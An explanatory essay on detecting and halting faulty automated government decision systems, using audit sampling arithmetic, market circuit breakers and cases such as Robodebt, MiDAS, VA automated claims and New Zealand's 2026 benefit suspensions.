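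A rule already in force should have prevented this. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or appear to be duplicates. Brokers must review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. Knight's first review mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Nobody asked what would happen if the program that sent out the orders failed. The SEC fined Knight US$12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant, whose review had to cover the link between the firm's limits and its orders.

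A threshold does not help much if it is too high. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US broker regulator FINRA, lists firms' unreasonable thresholds among its findings. It also criticises firms that raise a limit temporarily without making sure it goes back down. For some orders, FINRA recommends "hard" blocks, which nobody can override at the time. With a "soft" block, staff can release an order if they record why, and a supervisor later reviews their reasons. A benefit agency could put a hard block on its weekly volume and a soft block on any unusually large debt.

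### What stock-market halts can teach an agency

On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports the regulators' explanation that a trader had used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts (agreements to trade at a later date) tied to a share index. The algorithm sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster as panic increased the volume.

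An automatic pause helped end the fall. According to the official report, which Mother Jones (2010) quotes, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices stabilised when it resumed. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), says traders used the pause to enter, change or cancel orders. Five seconds was enough because buyers were ready to act. A benefit system should not restart by itself after a halt, because someone may need weeks to gather evidence.

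Regulators then introduced a five-minute halt for any stock that moved 10 per cent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes. They later replaced this with bands that limit how far a stock's price can move. They also lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market. The SEC gives the old thresholds as falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in the Dow Jones index. Since April 2013 they have been 7, 13 and 20 per cent in the broader S&P 500. At its worst on 6 May the Dow had fallen about 9 per cent, not quite enough to trigger a halt under the old rules. In January 2016 China set its thresholds too low, at 5 and 7 per cent, and abandoned them within days.

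Thresholds may also change how people behave. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) found that prices swing more as a market approaches a halt, which makes the halt more likely. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found that trading slowed near the threshold instead. In a benefit agency, staff are the most likely to react. An auditor who knows that one more error will stop the system may decide that a doubtful case is correct.

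### A weekly audit of 50 decisions

A sampled audit can find faults that don't show up in the system's own figures, because auditors use outside evidence. Suppose an agency tolerates an error rate of 5 per cent. Each week, auditors pick 50 decisions at random and fully re-examine them, obtaining payroll records where income matters. If 7 or more are wrong, the system halts.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding exactly *k* errors is

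C(50, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>50 − *k*</sup>

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 50. Adding up the results for 7 to 50 errors gives *q*, the chance of a halt in any one week.

To estimate the number of people affected, suppose the system makes at most 2,000 decisions a week. Auditors draw their sample at the end of each week and need two more weeks to finish, during which the system keeps running. On average, the system makes 2,000 × *p* × (1/*q* + 2) wrong decisions before it is halted.

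| True error rate | Chance of a halt each week | Average number of weekly audits until a halt | Average wrong decisions by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 85 | 8,700 |
| 8% | 10% | 10 | 1,900 |
| 10% | 23% | 4 | 1,300 |
| 20% | 90% | 1.1 | 1,200 |
| 30% | over 99% | 1.0 | 1,800 |

At an error rate of 30 per cent, the first audit will almost certainly stop the system. By then it will have run for three weeks and made 6,000 decisions, about 1,800 of them wrong. The cap limits the number of wrong decisions in those three weeks to 6,000, whatever the error rate. Without the cap, software deciding 20,000 cases a week would make 60,000 decisions in the same period, about 18,000 of them wrong. Finishing each audit a week sooner would prevent a third of the errors, with or without the cap.

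A fault that makes 8 per cent of decisions wrong harms about as many people as one that makes 30 per cent wrong, because it takes longer to catch. The agency can catch more of these moderate faults by also adding up the results of its checks every four weeks. If it halts the system when 18 or more of the 200 decisions checked in that time are wrong, a system with a 5 per cent error rate will fail this test about 1.2 per cent of the time, and one with a 10 per cent rate about 70 per cent of the time.

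Under the audit, errors at the tolerated rate can continue almost indefinitely. At 5 per cent, the capped system makes 100 wrong decisions a week, or 5,200 a year. The agency has to justify that figure separately and correct the wrong decisions when they are discovered.

Australian officials estimated that recalculating an apportioned debt would take 7.5 to 30 hours. If a full re-examination took as long, doing 50 a week would require 11 to 46 full-time staff. The sample does not have to grow with the caseload, though, because 50 random cases measure the error rate equally well whether the system decides 2,000 cases a week or 20,000.

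Like a pilot, the audit can miss a fault that affects few people, so auditors need an extra sample from any group that seems at risk. If auditors lack the evidence to settle 20 of the 50 cases and drop them, leaving 30, the chance of a halt at a 30 per cent error rate falls to 84 per cent.

### Random checks in US benefit programmes

US states already re-examine random unemployment insurance cases. Each state must sample paid claims every week, and investigators contact the claimant and employers to work out the correct payment. Most states must examine at least 480 paid claims a year, or about nine a week, and they also sample refused claims. Nine cases a week are enough to estimate a yearly error rate, but too few to decide reliably each week whether to halt the system. A sample of payments and refusals can also miss other decisions, such as fraud findings on old claims.

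In US food assistance, state reviewers re-examine a sample of cases every month, and federal reviewers check part of their work. States with high error rates can face financial penalties, which gives them a reason to find fewer mistakes. The Department of Agriculture published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016 because it had found the states' results unreliable. In 2017, Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about US$7 million to settle allegations that they had biased their reviews. An agency can reduce the pressure on auditors to find fewer mistakes by keeping them separate from the managers who run the system and not telling auditors how many errors their colleagues have found.

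The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had a different problem with its checks. It pays a monthly benefit to the families of veterans who died because of their military service, and since 2020 it has used software that can grant these claims without any human step. The department's internal watchdog, its Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), examined 160 of the roughly 8,100 claims the software granted in one year. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) says the evidence supported most of these grants, but nine contained errors that affected payments.

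From those nine errors, the inspector general estimated that the software had made at least US$2.7 million in improper payments. The central estimate was US$6.7 million, but it was very uncertain because the sample contained so few errors. Both sums include underpayments as well as money wrongly approved. *A VA system paid out millions in 'improper' claims* (Nieberg, 2026) describes a family who was approved for US$22,692 two days after applying. The veteran had died of hypertension, and only a medical opinion could have linked it to pulmonary hypertension, a different condition.

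The central estimate for payment errors was about 5 per cent of grants. At that rate, the software would probably have run for more than a year before the weekly audit of 50 cases halted it. But the inspector general found that all 160 decisions failed to list the evidence properly. If auditors had counted those failures, the system would have halted after the first audit. The agency therefore has to define what counts as a wrong decision before the audits begin. The benefits agency within the department maintains that its automated decisions comply with the law. An earlier audit found wrong decisions in 27 per cent of 60 blood-pressure claims that the department had handled with automation, according to Fox News. At that rate, each weekly audit would have about a 99 per cent chance of halting the system.

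### When auditors share the system's mistake

The benefits agency was already checking its automated grants, but its reviewers mainly checked whether the software had read the documents correctly and followed its rules. They did not check the letters for everything the law required. In April 2020 an analyst had reported that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, but officials closed the report that month without changing anything.

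The agency defended its shorter checklist by arguing that reviews of manual claims are meant to catch variation between staff, which software does not have. But because software applies a rule consistently, it is more important to check the rule. The agency has since revised the checklist, and VA OIG closed that recommendation in July 2026. Its recommendation to correct the automated decisions was still open in late August.

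The same problem weakened the tests of the July 2024 security update. A separate program checked and approved the update, but that program also expected 21 values. In Australia, an auditor who recalculated Robodebt demands by averaging would have found almost no errors. Auditors should therefore start from the law and the person's circumstances, without seeing the system's answer. The agency can also ask an outsider, such as a lawyer who represents claimants, to examine some of the same cases. If the outsider often disagrees with the auditors, the auditors may share a mistake.

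Outside audits can find errors that an agency misses, but they are usually too slow to protect many people. The inspector general first told officials about the survivor-benefit errors in March 2025, 18 months after the earliest decisions in the sample.

### Delaying the effect of a decision

An agency can also send a decision but take no money until someone has completed a check or a deadline has passed. Combined with the weekly audit, this can prevent much of the financial harm. Suppose the agency waits 28 days before collecting a debt. If the first audit halts the system after three weeks, the agency can withdraw all 6,000 notices before it has collected anything. People will still have received alarming letters, and some will have spent days looking for payslips. But if the fault takes ten audits to find, the agency will already have collected money from many people.

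A deadline protects only people who know about it. David Vela, the Michigan electrician whose notice went to an old address, would have lost part of his wages even if the state had waited three months. Requiring a completed check is safer than treating silence as agreement.

Waiting to stop payments costs money when the agency's suspicions are right. Suppose it suspects that 10,000 families each receive £100 a month they are not entitled to, and it is right about 40 per cent of them. Waiting a month means paying £400,000 that is not due, although the agency may recover some of it. Stopping the payments at once would take £600,000 from entitled families over the same month. The agency should also set a deadline for its checks, because a case that stays open for a year leaves the person uncertain and can allow an overpayment to grow.

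### Letting only staff decide against people

Under the last control, software may approve claims, but a person must make any decision to refuse, reduce or recover money. The survivor-benefit software worked this way, passing any claim it could not grant to staff. This prevents a wrong rule from automatically refusing thousands of people, while those with straightforward claims still get paid quickly. However, staff have to handle every difficult case, and those applicants wait longer.

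An approval can still harm the person who receives it. Some of the automated grants had the wrong start date or left out an allowance for people who needed a caregiver, so survivors could receive less than they were entitled to. A wrong grant may also lead to a debt years later, after the family has spent the money. The agency should audit approvals as well as refusals.

Human decisions can also be wrong. VA OIG (2026) estimated that staff made one or more errors in about 34 per cent of 27,100 cases involving proposed or final cuts to veterans' disability payments. The errors included giving people too little notice before a cut, but also never making a cut that was due, so the figure overstates the share of veterans who lost money. Staff need the evidence and enough time to use it, as with HMRC's Child Benefit checks.

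### What should continue during a halt

Halting a system that pays benefits can leave people without money for food or rent, whereas halting one that sends debt notices usually does little harm to the people who might receive them. Even when a system's error rate is at the tolerated 5 per cent, the weekly audit will halt it about once every 85 weeks on average. If that system makes 2,000 first payments a week and the halt lasts a fortnight, 4,000 people will needlessly wait longer for their money.

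Raising the threshold from 7 errors to 9 would make false alarms rarer, at less than one in 20 years. The system would still halt in 98 per cent of weeks at a 30 per cent error rate, but at a 20 per cent error rate the weekly chance of a halt would fall from 90 to 69 per cent. With a threshold of 15, even a 30 per cent error rate would trigger a halt in only 55 per cent of weeks. The agency should publish these trade-offs with the threshold so that outsiders can see whether it is too loose.

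The agency can also make the halt less harmful. It can stop new deductions and suspensions while continuing existing payments at the last amount staff verified. It can give new applicants a provisional payment while staff work through their claims, and promise not to recover overpayments from those who applied honestly. This may cost the public some money, but people who depend on the benefit will not have to wait for it while the agency finds out what went wrong.

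## Reading appeals, complaints and totals as warnings

An agency that has automated a process to save staff may not want to spend staff time on a weekly audit, but it will receive appeals, complaints and monthly totals anyway. These can show that something has changed, sometimes within days, though none of them measures how many decisions are wrong.

| Signal | When it usually arrives | What it can reveal | What it leaves unknown |
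|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in caseload or revenue | the same day or week | the process now reaches far more people | whether the extra decisions are right |
| Staff reports | days, once staff meet the people affected | a particular fault, often with its cause | how many people it affects |
| Non-response | when the deadline to reply passes | letters may not be arriving or making sense | whether the silent people owe anything |
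| Complaints | weeks | confusion, lost letters, repeated problems | the share of decisions that are wrong |
| Appeal rate | weeks or months | people have become more or less able or willing to object | whether they are right |
| Reversal rate | months | how often challenged decisions fail, and why | the error rate among unchallenged decisions |

Most early signals of an error are vague, and precise ones such as tribunal decisions come late. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) gives a median of 16 weeks for a tribunal to resolve a case involving Services Australia, and people have to go through internal review first. Reports from staff are valuable because they can be both early and specific.

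### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions, people appeal 2 per cent of them, and 90 per cent of the appeals succeed. The agency then knows of 1,800 wrong decisions and 200 that survived a challenge. Nobody has tested the other 98,000. If they are all right, 1.8 per cent of the agency's decisions are wrong, and if they are all wrong, the figure is 99.8 per cent. In general, if people appeal a share *a* of decisions and a share *r* of those appeals succeed, the error rate lies between

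*a* × *r* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*)

Even this range depends on appeals reaching the right answer. Some succeed because the person brings new evidence or the agency fails to turn up.

The reversal rate depends heavily on who appeals. Two hypothetical agencies each make 100,000 decisions. The first gets 5,000 wrong, and 36 per cent of the people who receive those wrong decisions appeal, as do about 0.2 per cent of everyone else. The second gets 60,000 wrong, but only 3 per cent of the people who receive them appeal, along with 0.5 per cent of everyone else. Both agencies receive 2,000 appeals and lose 1,800 of them, a reversal rate of 90 per cent, although the second makes 12 times as many mistakes.

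A random audit avoids this problem because auditors choose the cases. If they fully re-examine 400 decisions and find 120 wrong, the error rate is about 30 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400), or 4.5 percentage points either way. Among 100,000 decisions, that means roughly 25,500 to 34,500 mistakes. If the true number is 30,000, the 1,800 successful appeals have corrected only 6 per cent of them.

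The appeal rate has a different flaw, which is that appeals arrive weeks after the decisions they challenge, so the rate is most misleading just after a launch. Suppose staff decide 400 cases a week, people appeal 5 per cent of them, and each appeal takes eight weeks to arrive. The agency receives 20 appeals a week. Software then raises the pace to 20,000 decisions a week. For the next eight weeks the agency still receives 20 appeals a week, and if it divides these by its current output, the appeal rate appears to fall from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent. In the ninth week 1,000 appeals arrive, but by then the software has made 160,000 decisions. To avoid this, the agency should match each appeal to the week of the original decision and divide by the number of decisions made that week.

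### The 90 per cent claim against nH Predict

In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer. Their lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the insurer used it to cut off care too early and that it has a 90 per cent error rate. UnitedHealth says the software guides its staff and does not make coverage decisions.

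The 90 per cent is a reversal rate. According to the complaint, patients win more than nine in ten appeals against these refusals, but only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. At that rate, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. The share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent, depending on how many of the other 99,800 were wrong. A reversal also doesn't show that the software's estimate caused the wrong refusal, because a doctor working for the insurer may have made the mistake.

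Figures for the market as a whole give almost as wide a range. UnitedHealth and its competitors sell Medicare Advantage plans, the private version of the US public health programme for older people. KFF, a health research organisation, found that in 2024 these insurers refused about 4.1 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly overturned about 81 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. The formula puts the share of all refusals that were at least partly wrong between 9 and 98 per cent.

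A federal audit gives a much better idea of the true rate. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a review of 250 refusals, chosen at random from those issued by 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers during one week in June 2019. Doctors and coding experts found that 13 per cent of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 81 per cent, though still a serious problem for the patients concerned. The audit predates the lawsuit and covered many kinds of treatment, so it can't settle how often nH Predict is wrong. That would require a similar sample of cases in which staff used it.

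### Appeals and revenue under MiDAS

Michigan's auditor general published appeal results for MiDAS in February 2016. Judges affirmed 8 per cent of the fraud findings that reached them and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Some of the rest may have been at least partly right, because a case that a judge sends back is still undecided and a modified finding may be partly right, but OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) called the result a 92 per cent error rate.

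The auditor found that judges sided with the agency in only 21 per cent of appeals that did not involve fraud, compared with 8 per cent of those that did. So the agency's other decisions were also doing badly on appeal.

Michigan is one of the few places where outsiders can compare appealed cases with the rest. About 4,900 fraud findings, some 7 per cent of the total, had been settled on appeal, and 92 per cent of those had failed. From these figures alone, the failure rate for all findings could have been anywhere from 7 to 99 per cent. In a later review, the state reversed about 70 per cent of the findings that nobody had appealed, which is a majority but more than 20 points below the failure rate on appeal.

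The appeal results also came too late. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had stopped issuing fraud findings made by software alone in August 2015, six months before the auditor reported. The queue of appeals was visible much sooner, peaking at more than 26,000 cases of all kinds in April 2015, according to FOX 17. Instead of waiting for judges to work through the queue, the agency could have investigated a random sample of 100 of the waiting fraud cases itself.

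The growth of the penalty fund was another early signal. The Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* reports that the fund grew from US$3.1 million to US$102.5 million in four years, a finding by the state's House Fiscal Agency, which analyses budgets for legislators. This rise of more than thirtyfold should have led someone to ask whether fraud had really increased that much. By 2016 the fund held about US$155 million, and Michigan Public reports that legislators had just taken US$10 million from it to help balance the state budget.

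### Robodebt's complaints and the "20 per cent error rate"

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's office recorded 241 complaints about the online system's debts from November 2016 to January 2017. In 2016, 126,571 people received debt notices under that system, so there was about one complaint for every 525 recipients. A manager could easily have taken such a low rate as a good result.

Glenn explains that the count left out complaints from September and October, when the office was not yet recording complaints about the online system separately. The total number of times people contacted the office about Centrelink, the department's benefits service, was a clearer warning. It rose 87 per cent, from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017.

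Complaints then fell, even though the software still had its main fault, which was averaging people's income. Of the 331 complaints that the Commonwealth Ombudsman had counted by the end of March, only 90 arrived in February and March. By then the department had made the process less confusing.

Meanwhile, journalists were reporting a 20 per cent error rate. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* dates the first public alarm to December 2016 and early January 2017, when media articles claimed the rate was high. *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system* (Bushell-Embling, 2017) put the errors at around 4,000 of the 20,000 debt notices sent each week. Glenn objected that the 20 per cent was the share of people who received a letter about a discrepancy, explained it and never got a debt, so it did not refer to debts. He considered it reasonable for the department to ask them for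 an explanation.

Glenn was right that a mistaken lead is different from a false debt. But the figure was no evidence that the other 80 per cent were correct. Many of those people had not replied, or had accepted an annual total without realising that the software would average it. The share of debts that were wrong could have been close to zero or close to 100 per cent.

Later totals still greatly understated the error. Law Society Journal's *Bringing robo-debts before the law* reports that by March 2019 the department had raised 500,281 debts, of which it had reduced 57,386, partly waived 24,788 and fully waived 31,160. Together, these make up 23 per cent of the debts raised, if none was counted twice. Some of them may have been valid, because agencies also waive debts for reasons such as hardship. Yet the government later promised to refund or cancel about 470,000 averaged debts, around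 four times as many as the department had reduced or waived by March 2019.

### Why people with false debts stay silent

Glenn describes two women who did not object in time and whose debts were both about five times too large. The letters to Ms G went to an online government account she had set up only for Medicare, the public health scheme. She found the notice a few days before giving birth, and her baby was then ill in hospital. She emailed asking for an explanation, and an officer tried once to phone her. The department sent the debt to a collection agency while she was still trying to sort it out. After she produced payslips, the debt fell from A$2,914.20 to A$610.07.

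While Ms B was overseas, the department's letters to her went to her parents' house, where she had not lived for years. A compliance officer later cut her debt from A$1,441.64 to A$267.51. Once the reply deadline passed, the department's records would have looked the same for these two women as for people who knew they owed the money.

Some people choose not to object. Carney (2018) writes in *Robo-Debt Illegality* that many who received demands feared they had done something wrong, assumed that Centrelink must know what it was doing, and tried to pay quickly. Others could not get old payslips. These obstacles are worst for people with old, short or irregular jobs, for whom averaging was also most likely to give wrong results. The people who stayed silent may therefore have had more false debts than those who objected, so an agency cannot assume that the people with the strongest cases will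 object.

OPEN MINDS reports that Michigan's state auditor found the unemployment agency had not given proper notice in 2014 to people MiDAS accused, so they could not appeal in time. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) adds that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people of fraud. Poor notices reduce appeals, so an agency that sends them can have a lower appeal rate than one that applies the same rule but sends good notices.

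An internal review that upholds a decision is also weak evidence that the decision was right. Ms D, the casual worker whose demand later fell to A$332.21, asked for a reassessment online because she suspected averaging. According to her complaint, she got a text message at 2 am the next day saying the department had upheld the debt. An officer did look at Ms H's file, but wrongly decided that she had worked for the whole year. Complaint records can also be incomplete. Ms D said she had contacted the department's complaints service, but the department told Glenn it had no record of a formal complaint.

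### Tribunal rulings that nobody passed on

People who disputed a Robodebt demand could ask for two internal reviews and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace the department's decision with its own. The tribunal's first level heard these cases in private and did not publish the results. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) cites the royal commission's finding that tribunal members made 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for using averaging to prove a debt. They accepted it in about 114 others.

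Together, that is about one ruling for every 860 averaged debts, which is almost useless as a sample for estimating an error rate. But a tribunal gives reasons, and those can apply to cases that nobody has appealed. If a member reduces a debt because someone has found a missing payslip, the agency learns about one file, but if the member rules that an annual total cannot prove what a person earned in a particular fortnight, that reasoning applies to every debt calculated the same way.

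Terry Carney, a law professor who also sat on the tribunal, made a ruling of that second kind in March 2017. Before deciding the case, he sent the department a list of legal questions and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written reply left two questions unanswered and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. It later concluded that it had no grounds to challenge his ruling, but it did not mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases, although its duty to litigate fairly required it to. The department raised about 480,000 debts between the start of 2017 and August 2019.

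According to Kyrou, the department justified continuing to use averaging by noting that not every tribunal member rejected it. About one ruling in five did not reject it. But an agency that applies a rule to hundreds of thousands of people needs a settled answer when rulings on it conflict. The department could have taken a case to the tribunal's second level, which usually publishes its decisions. In May 2018 someone advised against doing so in one case because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Austaxpolicy describes the only case to have reached the second level by then or soon after. The department had already accepted that it needed actual fortnightly earnings, but the recipient brought the case because the remaining debt still seemed too high.

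Senior officials in the department did not know what the tribunal had ruled. The royal commission found that nobody had told the department's secretary, its most senior official, about the adverse rulings. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read Carney's ruling. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission's finding that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, "was shielded from the adverse publicity" that would have followed if people had understood how many rulings there were.

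Carney also blamed the Ombudsman for not pressing the legal question, though the royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. Carney was not a neutral observer, since the department had ignored his ruling, but the commission's findings largely support his account.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies tell senior officials about important rulings and that the tribunal publish them. A new tribunal opened in October 2024. It must publish significant decisions, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. Kyrou, who headed the old tribunal, thought it would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017 if it had had these powers. He acknowledged that an agency could still avoid a ruling from the new tribunal's senior panel by offering to settle.

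An agency can still disagree with a ruling after it is published. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on the method the Department of Social Services was using to recalculate apportioned debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman records that in October the department announced it would follow its own interpretation of the law. This time the disagreement was public, so recipients and their lawyers could respond to it.

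### New Zealand's benefit suspensions in 2026

In 2025 New Zealand's parliament passed a law requiring many benefit recipients to confirm their circumstances once a year. The Ministry of Social Development then wrongly suspended more than 30,000 payments. The ministry's review found two separate faults, according to the Otago Daily Times.

The larger one was a drafting error. The annual check was not supposed to affect the Winter Energy Payment, which helps pensioners and others with heating costs. But staff preparing the law mistakenly assumed that pensioners' and veterans' winter payments did not need an explicit exemption. As a result, the ministry wrongly suspended 16,720 of these payments. The largest loss was NZ$468.21.

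The other fault was a backlog of forms. More people than expected reported changes, and more of them used paper forms. Staff could not process these in time, so payments stopped for people who had already replied. This affected 2,460 main benefits, worth more than NZ$800,000, and 11,990 supplementary payments, such as help with rent or disability costs, worth NZ$1.7 million. These sums already account for the NZ$2.5 million that the newspaper gives as the total arrears, so that total seems to leave out the winter payments.

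A staff member raised the winter payment problem on 30 April, and staff and clients kept reporting it for three months. Colleagues replied that the system was working as the legislation intended, which the review called "technically correct". Because each report appeared to concern one client, nobody connected them. Senior leaders heard about the problem on 13 August, 15 weeks after the first report.

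Checking whether the software followed the law would not have found this fault, because the software did follow it. Someone had to compare the law with the policy behind it, as the staff member who questioned the suspensions in April had in effect done. Counting suspended winter payments by the recipient's age could also have exposed the fault, because the ministry would have found thousands of pensioners in a group where it expected none.

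The backlog needed a different kind of warning. A daily count of unread forms would have predicted the harm, because the number grew before the payments stopped. Instead, the ministry sent people automatic emails saying it would suspend their payments, and many recipants contacted staff who were already overloaded. An IT update also disrupted email notifications, so some people did not know they had a letter waiting online.

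For a while, nobody in government could say how many people had lost money, because the information was in the ministry's individual client files. An earlier Otago Daily Times report says the prime minister and the responsible minister both denied in Parliament that anyone had wrongly lost a main benefit. When an opposition MP asked again whether the delays had led to cuts, the minister answered "Possibly".

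The two faults also need different remedies. The review recommended amending the law to exempt pensioners' winter payments, but that would not address the backlog. To address it, the ministry needs either enough staff to read the forms or a rule that payments continue once a form has arrived.

### A monitoring routine

An agency can connect scattered reports only if it knows which rule produced each decision. The software should record the rule, its version and the data it used, and staff should attach every appeal, complaint and query to that record. Otherwise a larger total can hide the errors from a bad rule. In Australia in 2016, only 8 per cent of the 1.57 million people who received debt notices got them from the online system. If staff normally corrected 5 per cent of other debts but had to correct 30 per cent of those from the online system, the combined rate would be 7 per cent,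 which might not worry anyone.

The agency should then compare each group with a baseline, preferably the same kind of case from before the change. If no earlier figures exist, it can use other decisions made in the same weeks, as in the comparison of Michigan's fraud and non-fraud appeals. It should include cases that it settled, waived or dropped before a hearing. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's review of four Australian agencies found that they could do more to learn from their tribunal cases, especially settled ones.

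A cumulative-sum test can then find a rise that is too small to stand out in any single week. Suppose a rule normally leads to 10 objections a week, and the agency wants to know quickly if that number doubles. Each week it takes the number of new objections, *x*, and updates a running score:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + *x* − 15)

The 15 is halfway between the normal level and the level that would cause concern. In a normal week *x* is below 15, so the score stays at or near zero. When objections stay high, the excess builds up, and the agency investigates once the score reaches 10.

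For example, if an agency receives 14, 18, 17, 19 and 18 objections in five successive weeks, the score goes 0, 3, 5, 9, 12, and the test raises an alarm in the fifth week. An alarm set at 20 objections in a week would have missed this increase. If objections vary randomly around 10 a week, a false alarm should occur less than once in 50 years. If the average doubles, the test will usually detect it within three weeks. When the caseload changes, the agency has to adjust the baseline, allowing for the delay before objections arrive.

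Agencies should respond to some signals without waiting for a statistical test. A single tribunal ruling that a method is unlawful needs legal attention, even if the agency has won its last hundred appeals. So does a single staff report that a rule is affecting people it was never meant to reach. Staff will sometimes be mistaken, but a lawyer or policy official can usually check the report against the rule in a few hours.

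The routine also needs a deadline for escalating the problem to someone who can pause the system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends reporting tribunal results to senior executives every quarter. That is often enough for learning general lessons, but at Robodebt's pace of 20,000 letters a week, an agency would send 260,000 letters between reports. An agency could instead give staff one week to examine an alarm and a second week to explain it in writing or escalate it. In New Zealand, a two-week deadline would have brought the winter payment problem to senior leaders by 14 May, 13 weeks before they heard of it.

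## Stopping the system and correcting past decisions

Once an agency has confirmed that a rule is wrong, it has to stop making new decisions under it and suspend collection, then find everyone affected, reverse the decisions, repay the money and compensate people for other losses. The agency can take the first two steps within days, and can resume decisions and collection if the alarm proves false. Tracing and repaying people may take years, and they should not keep losing money in the meantime.

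| Step | Quicker option | Reason to choose it | More cautious option | Reason to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt new decisions | halt on serious doubt | fewer people to repay later | wait for firm legal advice | avoids stopping a lawful process |
| Suspend collection | suspend it for everyone the rule touched | protects people who never saw a notice | suspend it only for people who object | valid debts keep coming in |
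| Find everyone affected | search the records for every use of the rule | does not depend on complaints | also invite people to come forward | reaches people whose records are wrong |
| Reverse decisions | cancel them in bulk | immediate, and needs few staff | re-examine each case | keeps the decisions that were right |
| Repay | pay into accounts already on file | reaches people who would not claim | ask people to apply | avoids paying into old accounts |
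| Compensate | pay a fixed sum | simple and predictable | assess each person's loss | matches the payment to the harm |

Agencies can easily forget to suspend debt collection because halting new decisions seems like enough to stop the system. Someone who received a debt notice last year may still be losing part of their wages. Carr reports that some people accused by MiDAS lost their homes to foreclosure, others had vehicles repossessed, and some still fail credit checks. An agency can't easily return a foreclosed home, but it can still collect a valid debt six months late.

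### The Robodebt timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Staff start averaging income without asking employers for records |
| January–February 2017 | The department pauses the online system, then restarts it with the same averaging rule |
| February 2019 | Madeleine Masterton challenges her debt in the Federal Court |
| June 2019 | Deanna Amato brings a second challenge |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging does not comply with the law |
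| 19 November 2019 | The department stops raising debts from averaging alone |
| 27 November 2019 | The government concedes Amato's case |
| 29 May 2020 | The government promises to refund or cancel 470,000 debts |
| November 2020 | The government settles a class action |
| 11 June 2021 | The Federal Court approves that settlement |
| October 2022 | The government drops the debts of 197,000 people still under review |
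| September 2024 | The claimants' lawyers appeal against the first settlement |
| September 2025 | The government agrees to pay a further A$475 million |
| 23 June 2026 | The Federal Court approves the second settlement |

About eight weeks passed between the Solicitor-General's advice and the halt. At the scheme's average pace since July 2016, the department would have raised around 30,000 more debts in that time, though not all of them by averaging.

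The refunds returned money the department had collected. Under the first settlement, the government paid A$112 million to cover interest for some of the people affected and legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The government also agreed not to pursue certain invalid debts. The second settlement compensates people for the harm the scheme caused.

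According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The law firm running the scheme expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while payments for individual assessments start in mid-2028. Offering a choice is sensible, because someone with modest losses may prefer a quick, certain sum. But anyone who wants an assessment of how the agency's fault affected them will wait until 13 years after the first debt demands based on averaged income.

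The A$475 million is for claimants, and the government is paying up to A$73.5 million more for legal and administrative costs. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered, so the average payment will be roughly A$3,800. The article puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) said that people had to register by 6 March 2026 to receive compensation, though the court later accepted late registrations until 15 May. If all registrants were among the roughly 433,000 people with averaged debts, fewer than three in ten of that group registered. Some of the others may have felt they had lost little, while others had probably moved or wanted nothing more to do with the department.

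### The MiDAS timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2015 | Claimants and a trade union sue in federal court |
| August 2015 | The agency stops issuing fraud findings made by software alone |
| September 2015 | Grant Bauserman sues the agency in a state court |
| Early 2017 | The agency settles the federal case |
| July 2017 | A state appeal court rules that Bauserman and his fellow claimants sued too late |
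| August 2017 | The agency finishes reviewing its fraud findings |
| April 2019 | The Michigan Supreme Court revives most of the case |
| July 2022 | The same court rules that the claimants can seek damages |
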